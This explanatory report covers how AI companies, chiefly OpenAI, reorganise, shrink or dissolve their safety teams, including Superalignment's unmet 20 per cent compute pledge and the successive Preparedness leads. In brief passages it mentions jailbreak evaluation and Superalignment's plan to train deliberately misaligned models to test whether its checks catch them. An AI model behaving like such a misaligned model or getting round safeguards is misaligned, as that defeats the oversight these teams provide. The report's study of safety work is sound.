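# What happens to safety teams when AI companies reorganise

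## What do safety teams do, and what can a reorganisation change?

A safety team is a group inside an AI company whose main task is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's own models. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Microsoft each have several such teams. The teams work inside the companies because only the developer and any outsiders it admits can test a new model in the weeks or months before its public release, and only the developer can retrain the model or hold it back.

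A safety team depends on its employer for salaries, computers, the models it studies and permission to talk about them. A company that merges two laboratories, changes owner or restructures its teams can alter any of these, sometimes without intending to. The public tends to hear only that the company has "disbanded" its safety team, "moved" it or "folded" it into something else. How much the change matters depends on what work the team did and how much of that work can continue.

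### Five kinds of team

Alignment teams study how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, do what their developers and users intend. Their staff mostly run experiments. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement, describes a role building machine-learning experiments that help the company understand and steer powerful systems. The tasks in a London version of the post, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, include checking whether safety techniques hold up, running training experiments with several AI agents at once, and building tools to evaluate jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) written by other language models. This work is easy to postpone because little of it has a launch date and an alignment team can lose six months without any customer noticing.

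Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out acts such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems, or give someone serious help with them. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team has done this work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* divides the team's work into measurement (tracking what the newest models can do), mitigation (keeping safeguards in step with them) and coordination (getting the rest of the company to act). One job on the team, described in OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, is to forecast how the most advanced models might cause severe harm, so that the testers know what to test for.

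The testers also need thresholds to test a model against. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a severe harm, and sorts models into three tiers for most of the dangers it covers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI first runs evaluations that it can easily repeat on many models. Some of these can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but they cannot establish that it has, so the company also uses experts who attack the model by hand and slower tests by outsiders. In some cases where OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. All of this testing requires time with the model before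 its release.

Of the work safety teams do, product safety and content policy is the most like moderating a social network. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a Safeguards team that writes the rules on what customers may do with Claude, tests the models for harmful output, enforces the rules while people are using the product and looks for new kinds of misuse. *Safeguards Policy Analyst*, an advertisement on the job board of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, describes an analyst who reads flagged material, some of it sexual or violent, designs automated systems to catch more of it, and tells the policy writers where their rules have gaps. Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager, Frontier Risk* assesses new products for safety risks, and its *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* connects the research, product and safety staff during a release. A company with paying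 customers can hardly stop this work altogether, because flagged material keeps arriving.

Large technology firms usually use the term "responsible AI" for work on fairness, privacy, misuse and the social effects of AI products. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on "Sensitive Uses", which are systems that could affect someone's legal status or chances in life, injure people, or restrict their human rights. A system that decides who gets health care first would qualify, as would some cameras in public spaces. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 such cases from July 2025 to June 2026. Over the same period, the company reviewed almost 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. At that volume, much of the job is sorting out which requirements apply to each product. Microsoft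 now does this by having employees answer a few factual questions about the product.

Internal governance is the work of advising on whether a model may be released. At OpenAI, this is done by the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework, meaning its published rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set threshold. Members weigh the evidence on a model's risks and recommend safeguards. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and it draws on the group's recommendations to write a justification whenever it accepts the risk. Whoever can overrule those recommendations holds release authority, which is the power to delay or stop a model's training, internal use or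 launch.

Real teams can fit more than one of these categories. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes an Agent Safety group that turns real failures of AI agents into training material, which is partly alignment research and partly product safety. Different kinds of team also depend on one another. In an update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that watch how people use the models and pass what they learn back to the research teams. A reorganisation could break that connection even if it kept every team.

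### What "disbanded" can mean

In the simplest case, the company dismisses the team's members and loses much of what they knew. In the recent cases at OpenAI, people have more often stayed. When the company disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026, it moved the members to other divisions, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). A reorganisation can also change less, giving people a new manager while they keep their old tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

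Sometimes the two sides agree on the facts and argue over the word. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI told The Next Web, a technology news site that had repeated the story, that it had done no such thing. Yet nobody disputed the arrangement itself, according to the correction that now stands above The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026): senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI added that its research leaders on these subjects all report to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Whether a team still exists when its subjects have separate owners under one manager is partly a question of vocabulary, so it helps to have more than one word for what can happen:

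- Dissolved: the team ends as a unit, whether the company dismisses its members or gives them other work.
- Embedded: safety staff go to work inside the teams that build models or products. Whether this helps is a matter of long argument.
- Moved: the team stays together but goes to another part of the company.
- Shrunk: the team keeps its name and its task, with fewer people or less money.
- Siloed: the team survives but loses contact with the models, the information or the decisions that its work depends on.
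- Preserved: the team comes through with its people, its resources and its influence intact, or with more of them.

These terms overlap. For example, a company can dissolve a team by embedding its members. In September 2026 Google was due to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from its DeepMind laboratory to its global affairs division, which would make the team "moved". DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) noted internal worries about the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. If those worries prove right, the team will also be "siloed".

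### Six things to check

Telling these outcomes apart takes a comparison of the team before and after, on six points.

Headcount is the easiest number to find and the most common in news reports. The useful number is how many people still spend their time on safety work. After a team is dissolved, that may be far fewer than the number who kept a job.

A reorganisation can also change a safety team's budget and its compute, the computing capacity for training and running models. Companies ration compute among their research teams. In one advertisement for a research post, Anthropic offers "access to frontier models and significant computational resources" as an attraction, which suggests that researchers can't take either for granted.

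A team's reporting line is the chain of managers from the team up to the chief executive or the board. It determines who hears the team's warnings first and what else that person is responsible for. At Microsoft, a council under the president and the chief technology officer holds quarterly oversight meetings on responsible AI, and the programme's leaders also report to a board committee.

Safety teams need access to unreleased models to find problems while there is still time to fix them. Anthropic says in a job advertisement for its Model Evaluations team that it wants the team's results to influence decisions about training, which requires evaluators to see the model early. OpenAI's framework also implies a need for early access, because it requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest threshold, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to launch it.

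It is easy to overestimate a safety lead's authority over releases from the job title. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included determining when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its deployment, and that the work would inform release decisions. Informing those decisions is a weaker power than making them. How much authority a safety lead has depends on what happens when they oppose a release that the head of product supports.

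Finally, a reorganisation can change whether researchers are free to publish, and losing that freedom directly affects outsiders. OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, when it launches a model, and laws in California and the European Union now require it to document its risk assessments. But neither the system cards nor these laws guarantee that a researcher may publish a result the company would rather keep quiet.

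Headcount can be very misleading. Suppose a company has a team of 30 that tests whether models can help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. The company reorganises, lays nobody off, and announces that it has kept the team intact.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 30 | 30 |
| Compute and budget | 200 chips reserved for the team | 50 chips |
| Reporting line | Chief scientist, then chief executive | Policy director, then general counsel, then chief executive |
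| Access to unreleased models | Six weeks before launch, including versions without safeguards | Five days before launch, finished version only |
| Release authority | Team head can hold a launch until the chief executive rules | Team head sends advice to the head of product |
| Freedom to publish | Two-week check for trade secrets | Lawyers and press office must approve each paper, with no deadline |

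Suppose one full round of tests takes 2,800 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. Before the reorganisation, the team had 200 chips for 42 days, or 8,400 chip-days. That is enough for three rounds, so the team could test the model, ask for repairs, test again, and test once more if the repairs failed. Afterwards, it has 50 chips for five days, or 250 chip-days, which is about 9 per cent of a single round. Because the cuts in chips and time multiply, the team's testing capacity per launch falls by 97 per cent, even though its headcount stays the same.

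The other changes in the table make this worse. With only the finished version, the testers cannot easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or merely does not show it. If they do find something, they can only advise the person whose launch it would delay, and they may never be able to publish it. An organisation chart would show only that the same 30 people now report to someone else. If the company had instead dismissed ten of them and changed nothing else, the news coverage would have been worse, but the remaining 20 would still have had the chips and the time for three rounds, with fewer people to study the results.

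### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders rarely see all six points, so they have to piece them together from a few kinds of source, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

Company posts and job pages come from people who know the facts, and they are fairly reliable about who now works where, but the reasons they give for moves are less informative. In 2024, Google said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models. In 2026, it defended moving a responsibility team out of DeepMind by saying that this would bring its responsibility teams closer together. Google gave much the same reason for moves in opposite directions, so the reason explains little about either. Job pages also go out of date. OpenAI's advertisement for the Preparedness team was still online on 10 August 2026, after the team's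 reported break-up, which could support the company's denial or just mean that nobody had taken the page down.

Leaked memos show what managers told staff, which is often franker than what they told the public, but leakers choose which memos to release. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the Wall Street Journal's account of the 2026 move at Google drew on an internal email and message board discussions. An email from management is good evidence of the plan, but a message board is weaker evidence of what staff in general think, because people with a grievance are more likely to post.

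Anonymous staff can describe things no company would announce, such as a refused transfer request, but readers cannot judge how senior they are or what they want. Reporters also usually talk to them in the week of the announcement. The Google employees who feared losing touch with the developers of Gemini, the company's main AI model, spoke before the move took place, so their account is evidence of what informed people expected, not of what happened. The official reply is often no more useful. When Google restructured a small ethics team in early 2024, four people described the changes, and a spokesperson promised that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, as OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* relayed.

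Resignation letters and later interviews are first-hand accounts from named people, but those people were unhappy enough to leave, and they have no first-hand knowledge of what happened after they left. For example, The Next Web's article on the Preparedness team cited Jan Leike's charge that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Leike led an earlier safety team there and left in 2024, two years before the events in the article.

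Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is, because ten articles about a disbanded team may rest on one reporter's two sources. Blueprint for Free Speech relayed the Wall Street Journal, Çıtak relayed the newsletter Platformer, and The Next Web relayed the Financial Times. The Next Web has since conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

A lack of complaints about a reorganisation is hard to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, and the researchers warned that their colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If they are right, a reorganisation that draws no complaints may have done no harm, or it may have made staff afraid to object.

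## Why did OpenAI's Superalignment team last less than a year?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised a fifth of its computing capacity to the problem. By mid-May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned, and the company had dissolved it and reassigned its members. People who knew the team's work told reporters that it had never received anything close to the promised compute.

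### A problem for the future

OpenAI created the team to address a weakness in the usual way of making a model behave, as the company explained in *Introducing Superalignment*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers raters prefer. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any person, might produce a million lines of code that no rater could follow. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

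The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, make sure it was trustworthy, and then run it at enormous scale on the rest of the alignment problem. To train it, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

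OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the team had about 20 people and would probably never have more than a hundred. It had about 25 at the end. AI was supposed to do most of the work, so the team mainly needed chips. Leike described the strategy as turning "compute into alignment" and gave the example of having GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write an explanation of every artificial neuron in the much older GPT-2. Most of the explanations were poor, but researchers could keep improving this kind of work by using more compute.

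Superalignment came out of a reorganisation. OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two halves, one working on the company's current models and one on problems that had not yet appeared. After ChatGPT succeeded, the work on current models spread to other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred. Superalignment took over the work on future problems. Leike hoped that its methods would also help with GPT-5, but the split left the team with the research that was hardest to justify as a way to improve the product.

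The team's best-known publication, from December 2023, described experiments in which a weaker model, standing in for people, supervised a stronger one, standing in for a future system beyond their understanding. A few months earlier, Leike had outlined a related experiment to Filan, in which problems that a small model could solve would count as easy, and researchers would look for ways to make a large model do well on the hard ones too. According to a source quoted in Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team had bigger ideas but lacked the compute to pursue them.

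### What 20 per cent could mean

OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered everything the company could already use plus everything it had ordered. The pledge was for a share of a fixed quantity, measured in July 2023, so OpenAI did not have to increase the amount as it bought more chips. When Filan asked whether the proportion would stay the same as new compute came in, Leike said it would depend on how things went.

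Many people understood the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) wrote that OpenAI had pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to the team, and did not mention a cut-off date.

The schedule was much less clear than the quantity. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how the company would calculate the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years with the bulk in the fourth.

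The difference is large, as an invented example shows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips in July 2023 and its total doubled every year. A chip-year is one chip running for a year, and the percentages in brackets are shares of the company's total in that year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Chip-years over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
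| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 200 (20%) | 200 (10%) | 200 (5%) | 200 (2.5%) | 800 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 50 (5%) | 50 (2.5%) | 50 (1.25%) | 50 (about 0.6%) | 200 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 10 (1%) | 10 (0.5%) | 10 (0.25%) | 170 (about 2.1%) | 200 |

Both totals, 800 and 200, are defensible readings of the sentence. If it promises a fifth of the chips for four years, the team has the use of that whole fifth throughout, which gives 800. A fifth of the computing hours could instead be spread over the four years, at 5 per cent a year, for a total of 200.

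A fixed allowance also shrinks as a share of a growing company's computing. With 50 chips a year, the team's share falls from 5 per cent to 2.5, then 1.25, then about 0.6. Over the four years, the team gets 200 chip-years, or 1.3 per cent of the company's total. A reader who expected it to get a fifth of all OpenAI's computing every year would have expected 3,000 chip-years, 15 times as much.

The schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year is reasonable in some ways. The team could not use chips that had not yet arrived, and Leike said in July 2023 that it still had a lot of work to do on how to spend its share wisely. He also expected building the automated researcher to take about three years, so the team might well have needed the most compute in the fourth. But the team had to run its own experiments before then, and this schedule would also let OpenAI give it almost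 no compute until mid-2026 without breaking its promise.

OpenAI's announcement also left unclear which teams would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it had not promised the whole 20 per cent to Superalignment. It had, however, promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described its work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as separate from that effort.

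### Who decided about the chips

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra capacity for new projects, called "flex" compute inside OpenAI. Managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

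These sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, or losing shares that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back. They were probably also sympathetic to the team. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so the account lacks the managers' reasons. The managers may have needed the chips for a launch, or they may have thought that other research was a better use of them.

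One former member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, has spoken under his own name. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that the company had used the pledge to recruit people and then decided not to keep it. In Aschenbrenner's view, OpenAI had made the commitment because its leaders knew that something would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research. If so, quarterly budgeting was a poor way to carry it out, because the pledge had a four-year deadline and no interim deadlines, while product launches were usually due in a particular quarter.

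In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the team's actual share of compute at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware, as Tech Brew reported. If this was a share of everything OpenAI had at the time, it was a larger share of the July 2023 stock, because the total had grown. But even if the total had doubled, the team was getting only 2 to 4 per cent of the original stock, which is less than 5 per cent a year and far below 20. That is compatible with the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year, although nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI adopted that schedule. The old hardware makes the shortage worse, because an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one.

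### The board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire him and told him the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly regretted taking part, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Some reports said Sutskever still led Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving.

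The team had lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. Leike, its other leader, was in a weak position to take over. He was one of the two most senior employees who did not sign the staff's letter against the board, according to Aschenbrenner, who did not sign it either. OpenAI later fired Aschenbrenner and told employees it was for leaking, which he disputes. He told Patel that before he was fired, a company lawyer asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had done during the board crisis. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, but the question about loyalty suggests that some managers still connected the team with the attempt to remove Altman.

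Other safety staff were leaving too. Kahn counted at least six departures from various teams in the months before the dissolution, besides Sutskever and Leike. One of the six was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as a person. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August 2024. His estimate is consistent with Kahn's count, though people leave companies for many reasons.

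Kahn's sources disagreed about how much the November crisis contributed to the team's shortage of chips. Five said that compute became harder to get after the crisis, but one said that the trouble had existed from the team's first days. Both accounts could be true if the team was already short of chips in the summer of 2023 and the shortage worsened that winter. The timing matters for assigning blame, because nothing Sutskever did in November could have caused a shortage that summer.

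### Two resignations and a reply

Sutskever's departure became official in mid-May 2024. On 15 May Leike posted only "I resigned", as Popular Science noted in *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later, the day news outlets reported the end of the team, Leike published a long explanation. Leike wrote of having disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time before the disagreement reached a breaking point, and said that for months the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute. Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society.

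The order of events is slightly unclear. Kahn reported that the company told the remaining members about the dissolution after Leike had resigned. OpenAI said it had begun merging the team's work into its other research "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If the company was right, it was already breaking up the team before the leaders left, so their resignations cannot have been the original cause. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, as Gizmodo relayed in *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024).

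Altman first responded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The next day Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a longer reply signed by himself and Altman. They wrote that they did not yet know when future models would meet their safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with experience of real models guiding the work. They did not dispute that Leike's team had been short of compute.

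### Why it ended

The vague pledge made it easy to leave the team short of chips. Nobody had written down how many the team was due each month, so a manager could refuse a request in, say, January 2024 without admitting to breaking a promise. But the wording doesn't explain why managers kept refusing, since it also left them free to approve requests.

Sutskever's absence explains more. It fits the accounts of the five sources who saw things get worse after November, and it helps explain why a team OpenAI had launched with such fanfare had so few defenders by the spring. However, the team had more than four months with Sutskever as both chief scientist and board member, which was long enough for at least one quarterly budget. By every account, it still did not come close to getting 20 per cent. If the dissenting source is right, even a powerful sponsor could not get the team what it needed.

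The remaining possibility is that OpenAI's leaders did not think the research was worth that much compute. Leike had told Filan that nobody knew what aligning a superintelligence would involve, and that attempts to use GPT-4 for alignment research had failed because the model was not smart enough. A sensible manager could have concluded that it was too early to devote a fifth of the company's chips to automating such research, and that OpenAI would learn more from testing the models it was about to release. Kahn described the new approach as a turn away from theory. That is a little unfair to Superalignment, which ran experiments on existing models and wanted to run many more; the two sides disagreed mainly about how far ahead to look.

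Leike argued for looking further ahead because the methods had to exist before the company needed them. Leike described to Filan a future in which a model is probably safe, a few experts still have doubts, and every week of delay costs a billion dollars. The experts keep asking for another week but find nothing conclusive. Leike argued that a company could avoid this by becoming very good at measuring alignment in advance. A company that studies only its next model may not have those measurements when it later builds a model whose safety is in doubt.

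Salib found little comfort in the possibility of an honest disagreement. OpenAI had treated the danger as existential ten months earlier, and Salib thought it irresponsible to disband the team while the company's own chief scientist remained worried. Salib also did not believe that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were protecting their positions, since both leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable. Salib concluded that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The argument is stronger for Leike than for Sutskever, who had tried to remove the chief executive and would have had trouble staying whatever the company thought about risk. It also leaves out the possibility that Altman and Brockman took the risk seriously and expected to reduce it in another way.

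Of the three explanations, a disagreement over priorities seems the most important. It can explain a shortage that began before the board crisis, and Leike gave it as his reason for resigning. Altman has since been fairly open about it. Tech Brew reported that he told the New Yorker his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety. The team also lost Sutskever, the person best able to argue the other side.

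Disagreement over compute does not excuse how OpenAI handled the pledge, though. Aschenbrenner told Patel that people could reasonably debate how much compute the team deserved, and that the real complaint was that OpenAI had broken a public commitment. If the leadership thought 2 per cent was enough, it could have said so. In July 2024 five US senators asked in a *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company would honour the 20 per cent and, if not, what share safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was keeping its promise to give 20 per cent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). On 1 August Altman restated the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that Engadget reproduced in *OpenAI vows to provide the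 US government early access*. On that definition, OpenAI could count the chips it used to stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, work it had described as separate in July 2023.

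## What became of the OpenAI safety teams that followed?

After Superalignment ended in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved two more safety teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and went through three heads of another, Preparedness. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice-president who is also responsible for research. The company mostly reassigned staff instead of dismissing them, but several leaders left.

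| Team | Period | Leader | Size | Where the people and the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Not public | Economic researchers to the chief economist, the rest to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Six or seven | Staff to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist and resigned in July 2026 |
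| Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Not public | Mądry to research on AI reasoning |
| Preparedness | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Not public | Candela to a healthcare team |
| Preparedness | About March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody named in public | Not public | Several teams shared the work |
| Preparedness | February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Not public | Scandinaro to work on self-improving AI; separate leads for each danger |
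| Safety Systems | 2024 to July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Not public | Heidecke left; Saachi Jain took over, under Mia Glaese |
| Ethics | August 2025 to summer 2026 | Chloé Bakalar | Reportedly one | Bakalar left |

### AGI Readiness

AGI Readiness worked on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with AI that does most things as well as a person. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had been at the company for more than six years, first as a policy researcher and finally as an adviser to the executives and the board. His teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and had led the work on the first several system cards. They also published papers on regulation, AI agents and the control of computing hardware. By 2024 some of this work had become routine at OpenAI, so the company could close the team and still publish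 system cards, but it was less clear who would keep advising the board on what the company was not ready for.

In October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving and that the team was ending. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several reasons and found it hard to say which mattered most. One was that he could no longer publish on all the topics he thought important. He accepted that a company needs some control over what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but for him the constraints had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and knew that people discount policy ideas from someone on an AI company's payroll. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

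The newsletter Obsolete was suspicious of the last reason. It quoted a commenter who thought Brundage would surely have more to say, so if he was done advising the executives, they had probably stopped listening. That is possible, but the letter is friendlier than this reading suggests. Brundage encouraged people to work at OpenAI and said the company had offered to support his next project. But in his farewell message he told colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up, and warned them against groupthink. Obsolete also pointed out that someone in his position has a motive to be polite. A harsh letter might put safety-minded people off joining OpenAI, which would be a loss if its leaders were still open to persuasion. The mild tone is therefore only weak evidence that Brundage was content.

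He was blunter about AGI readiness, the subject of the team's work, saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world isn't either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that a company can be unready today and still be on course to be ready in time.

The team's economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The company spread the other members across other teams, and Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI researcher, to hand some projects to a team Achiam was building. The transfer was more orderly than the end of Superalignment, whose leaders had resigned within days of each other.

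Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in 2021, left in 2024 after the team closed, telling colleagues she could not see a place for herself to continue that kind of policy research. She later testified in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Campbell and a former board member told the court that the push to bring products to market had compromised OpenAI's commitment to safety, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell said the company had been very focused on research when she joined.

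Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the board's safety committee, gave the company's side at the same trial in May 2026. He said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the case. His statement is compatible with Campbell's experience, because a company can reassign a dissolved team's members and still have no use for part of their earlier work.

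### Mission Alignment

Altman had announced Achiam's team on 25 September 2024, about a month before Brundage's departure. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two important researchers announced the same day that they were leaving, which made the new team easy to overlook. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

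Despite the similar names, Mission Alignment's work was mostly different from Superalignment's. Some later articles present it as Superalignment's successor. Gizmodo says it "seems to have been", and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* says so without the hedge. According to Çıtak, OpenAI set up Mission Alignment to explain the company's goals to the public and to its own staff. Çıtak also mentions an aim that sounds like alignment research, keeping AI faithful to human intent in adversarial or high-stakes situations. But the team had six or seven people, against about 25 on Superalignment, and OpenAI had not promised it a fifth of its computing power, as it had Superalignment. Mission Alignment is more plausibly the successor to AGI Readiness, since it took over some of that team's projects.

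OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026. Platformer, which broke the story, reported that this had happened "in recent weeks". Çıtak dated it to Wednesday 11 February, which appears to be the date of the news rather than the decision. A spokesperson told reporters that the members would do similar work in their new teams and that fast-growing companies restructure all the time. Both statements may be true. The six members could still explain the company's mission from separate departments, but each would have a manager with other priorities, and nobody would be responsible for the work as a whole.

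Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist", assigned to study how the world would respond to AGI. Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company, was to help him. Brundage had divided readiness into the company's and the world's, and Achiam's job resembled the second half of Brundage's. This left one senior researcher and a collaborator on a subject that a team had worked on in 2024.

That arrangement lasted about five months. In July 2026 Achiam told colleagues he was leaving after nine years. A project that began in AGI Readiness and moved to Mission Alignment would by then have lost both teams in under two years, along with the two people who arranged its transfer. The economic research may have fared better, because it went to an executive whose main job was economics.

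### The heads of Preparedness

Unlike those two teams, Preparedness did work that OpenAI could not easily drop, because somebody has to test new models against the thresholds in the company's safety framework. OpenAI set the team up in late 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. The Information, a technology news site, reported the move, which came a few days before five US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who found the reassignment particularly alarming, because at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous person's judgement, but if it is even roughly right, the team's influence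 depended a good deal on who led it, and OpenAI could reduce that influence by reassigning its leader.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed the daily work. Candela stayed in the role until about the end of March 2025. About three weeks later he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, after years as a manager who no longer wrote code. There is no sign that anyone forced him out. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the second version of the framework, which it published that week, and would probably stay involved in some way.

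The company did not name a successor. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, in areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee under Sandhini Agarwal that advises on releases, took over decisions about safeguards. On paper this is a sensible division, with one group finding out what a model can do, another building the protections, and a committee judging whether they are enough.

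Divided work is harder to track, however. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that, even inside OpenAI, "I could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had done it, or who was responsible. The remark concerns safety procedures in general, and the employee may have left before the work was divided, so it cannot show that the division caused the confusion. It does suggest that OpenAI was already poor at tracking its safety commitments, which a divided team most needs to do.

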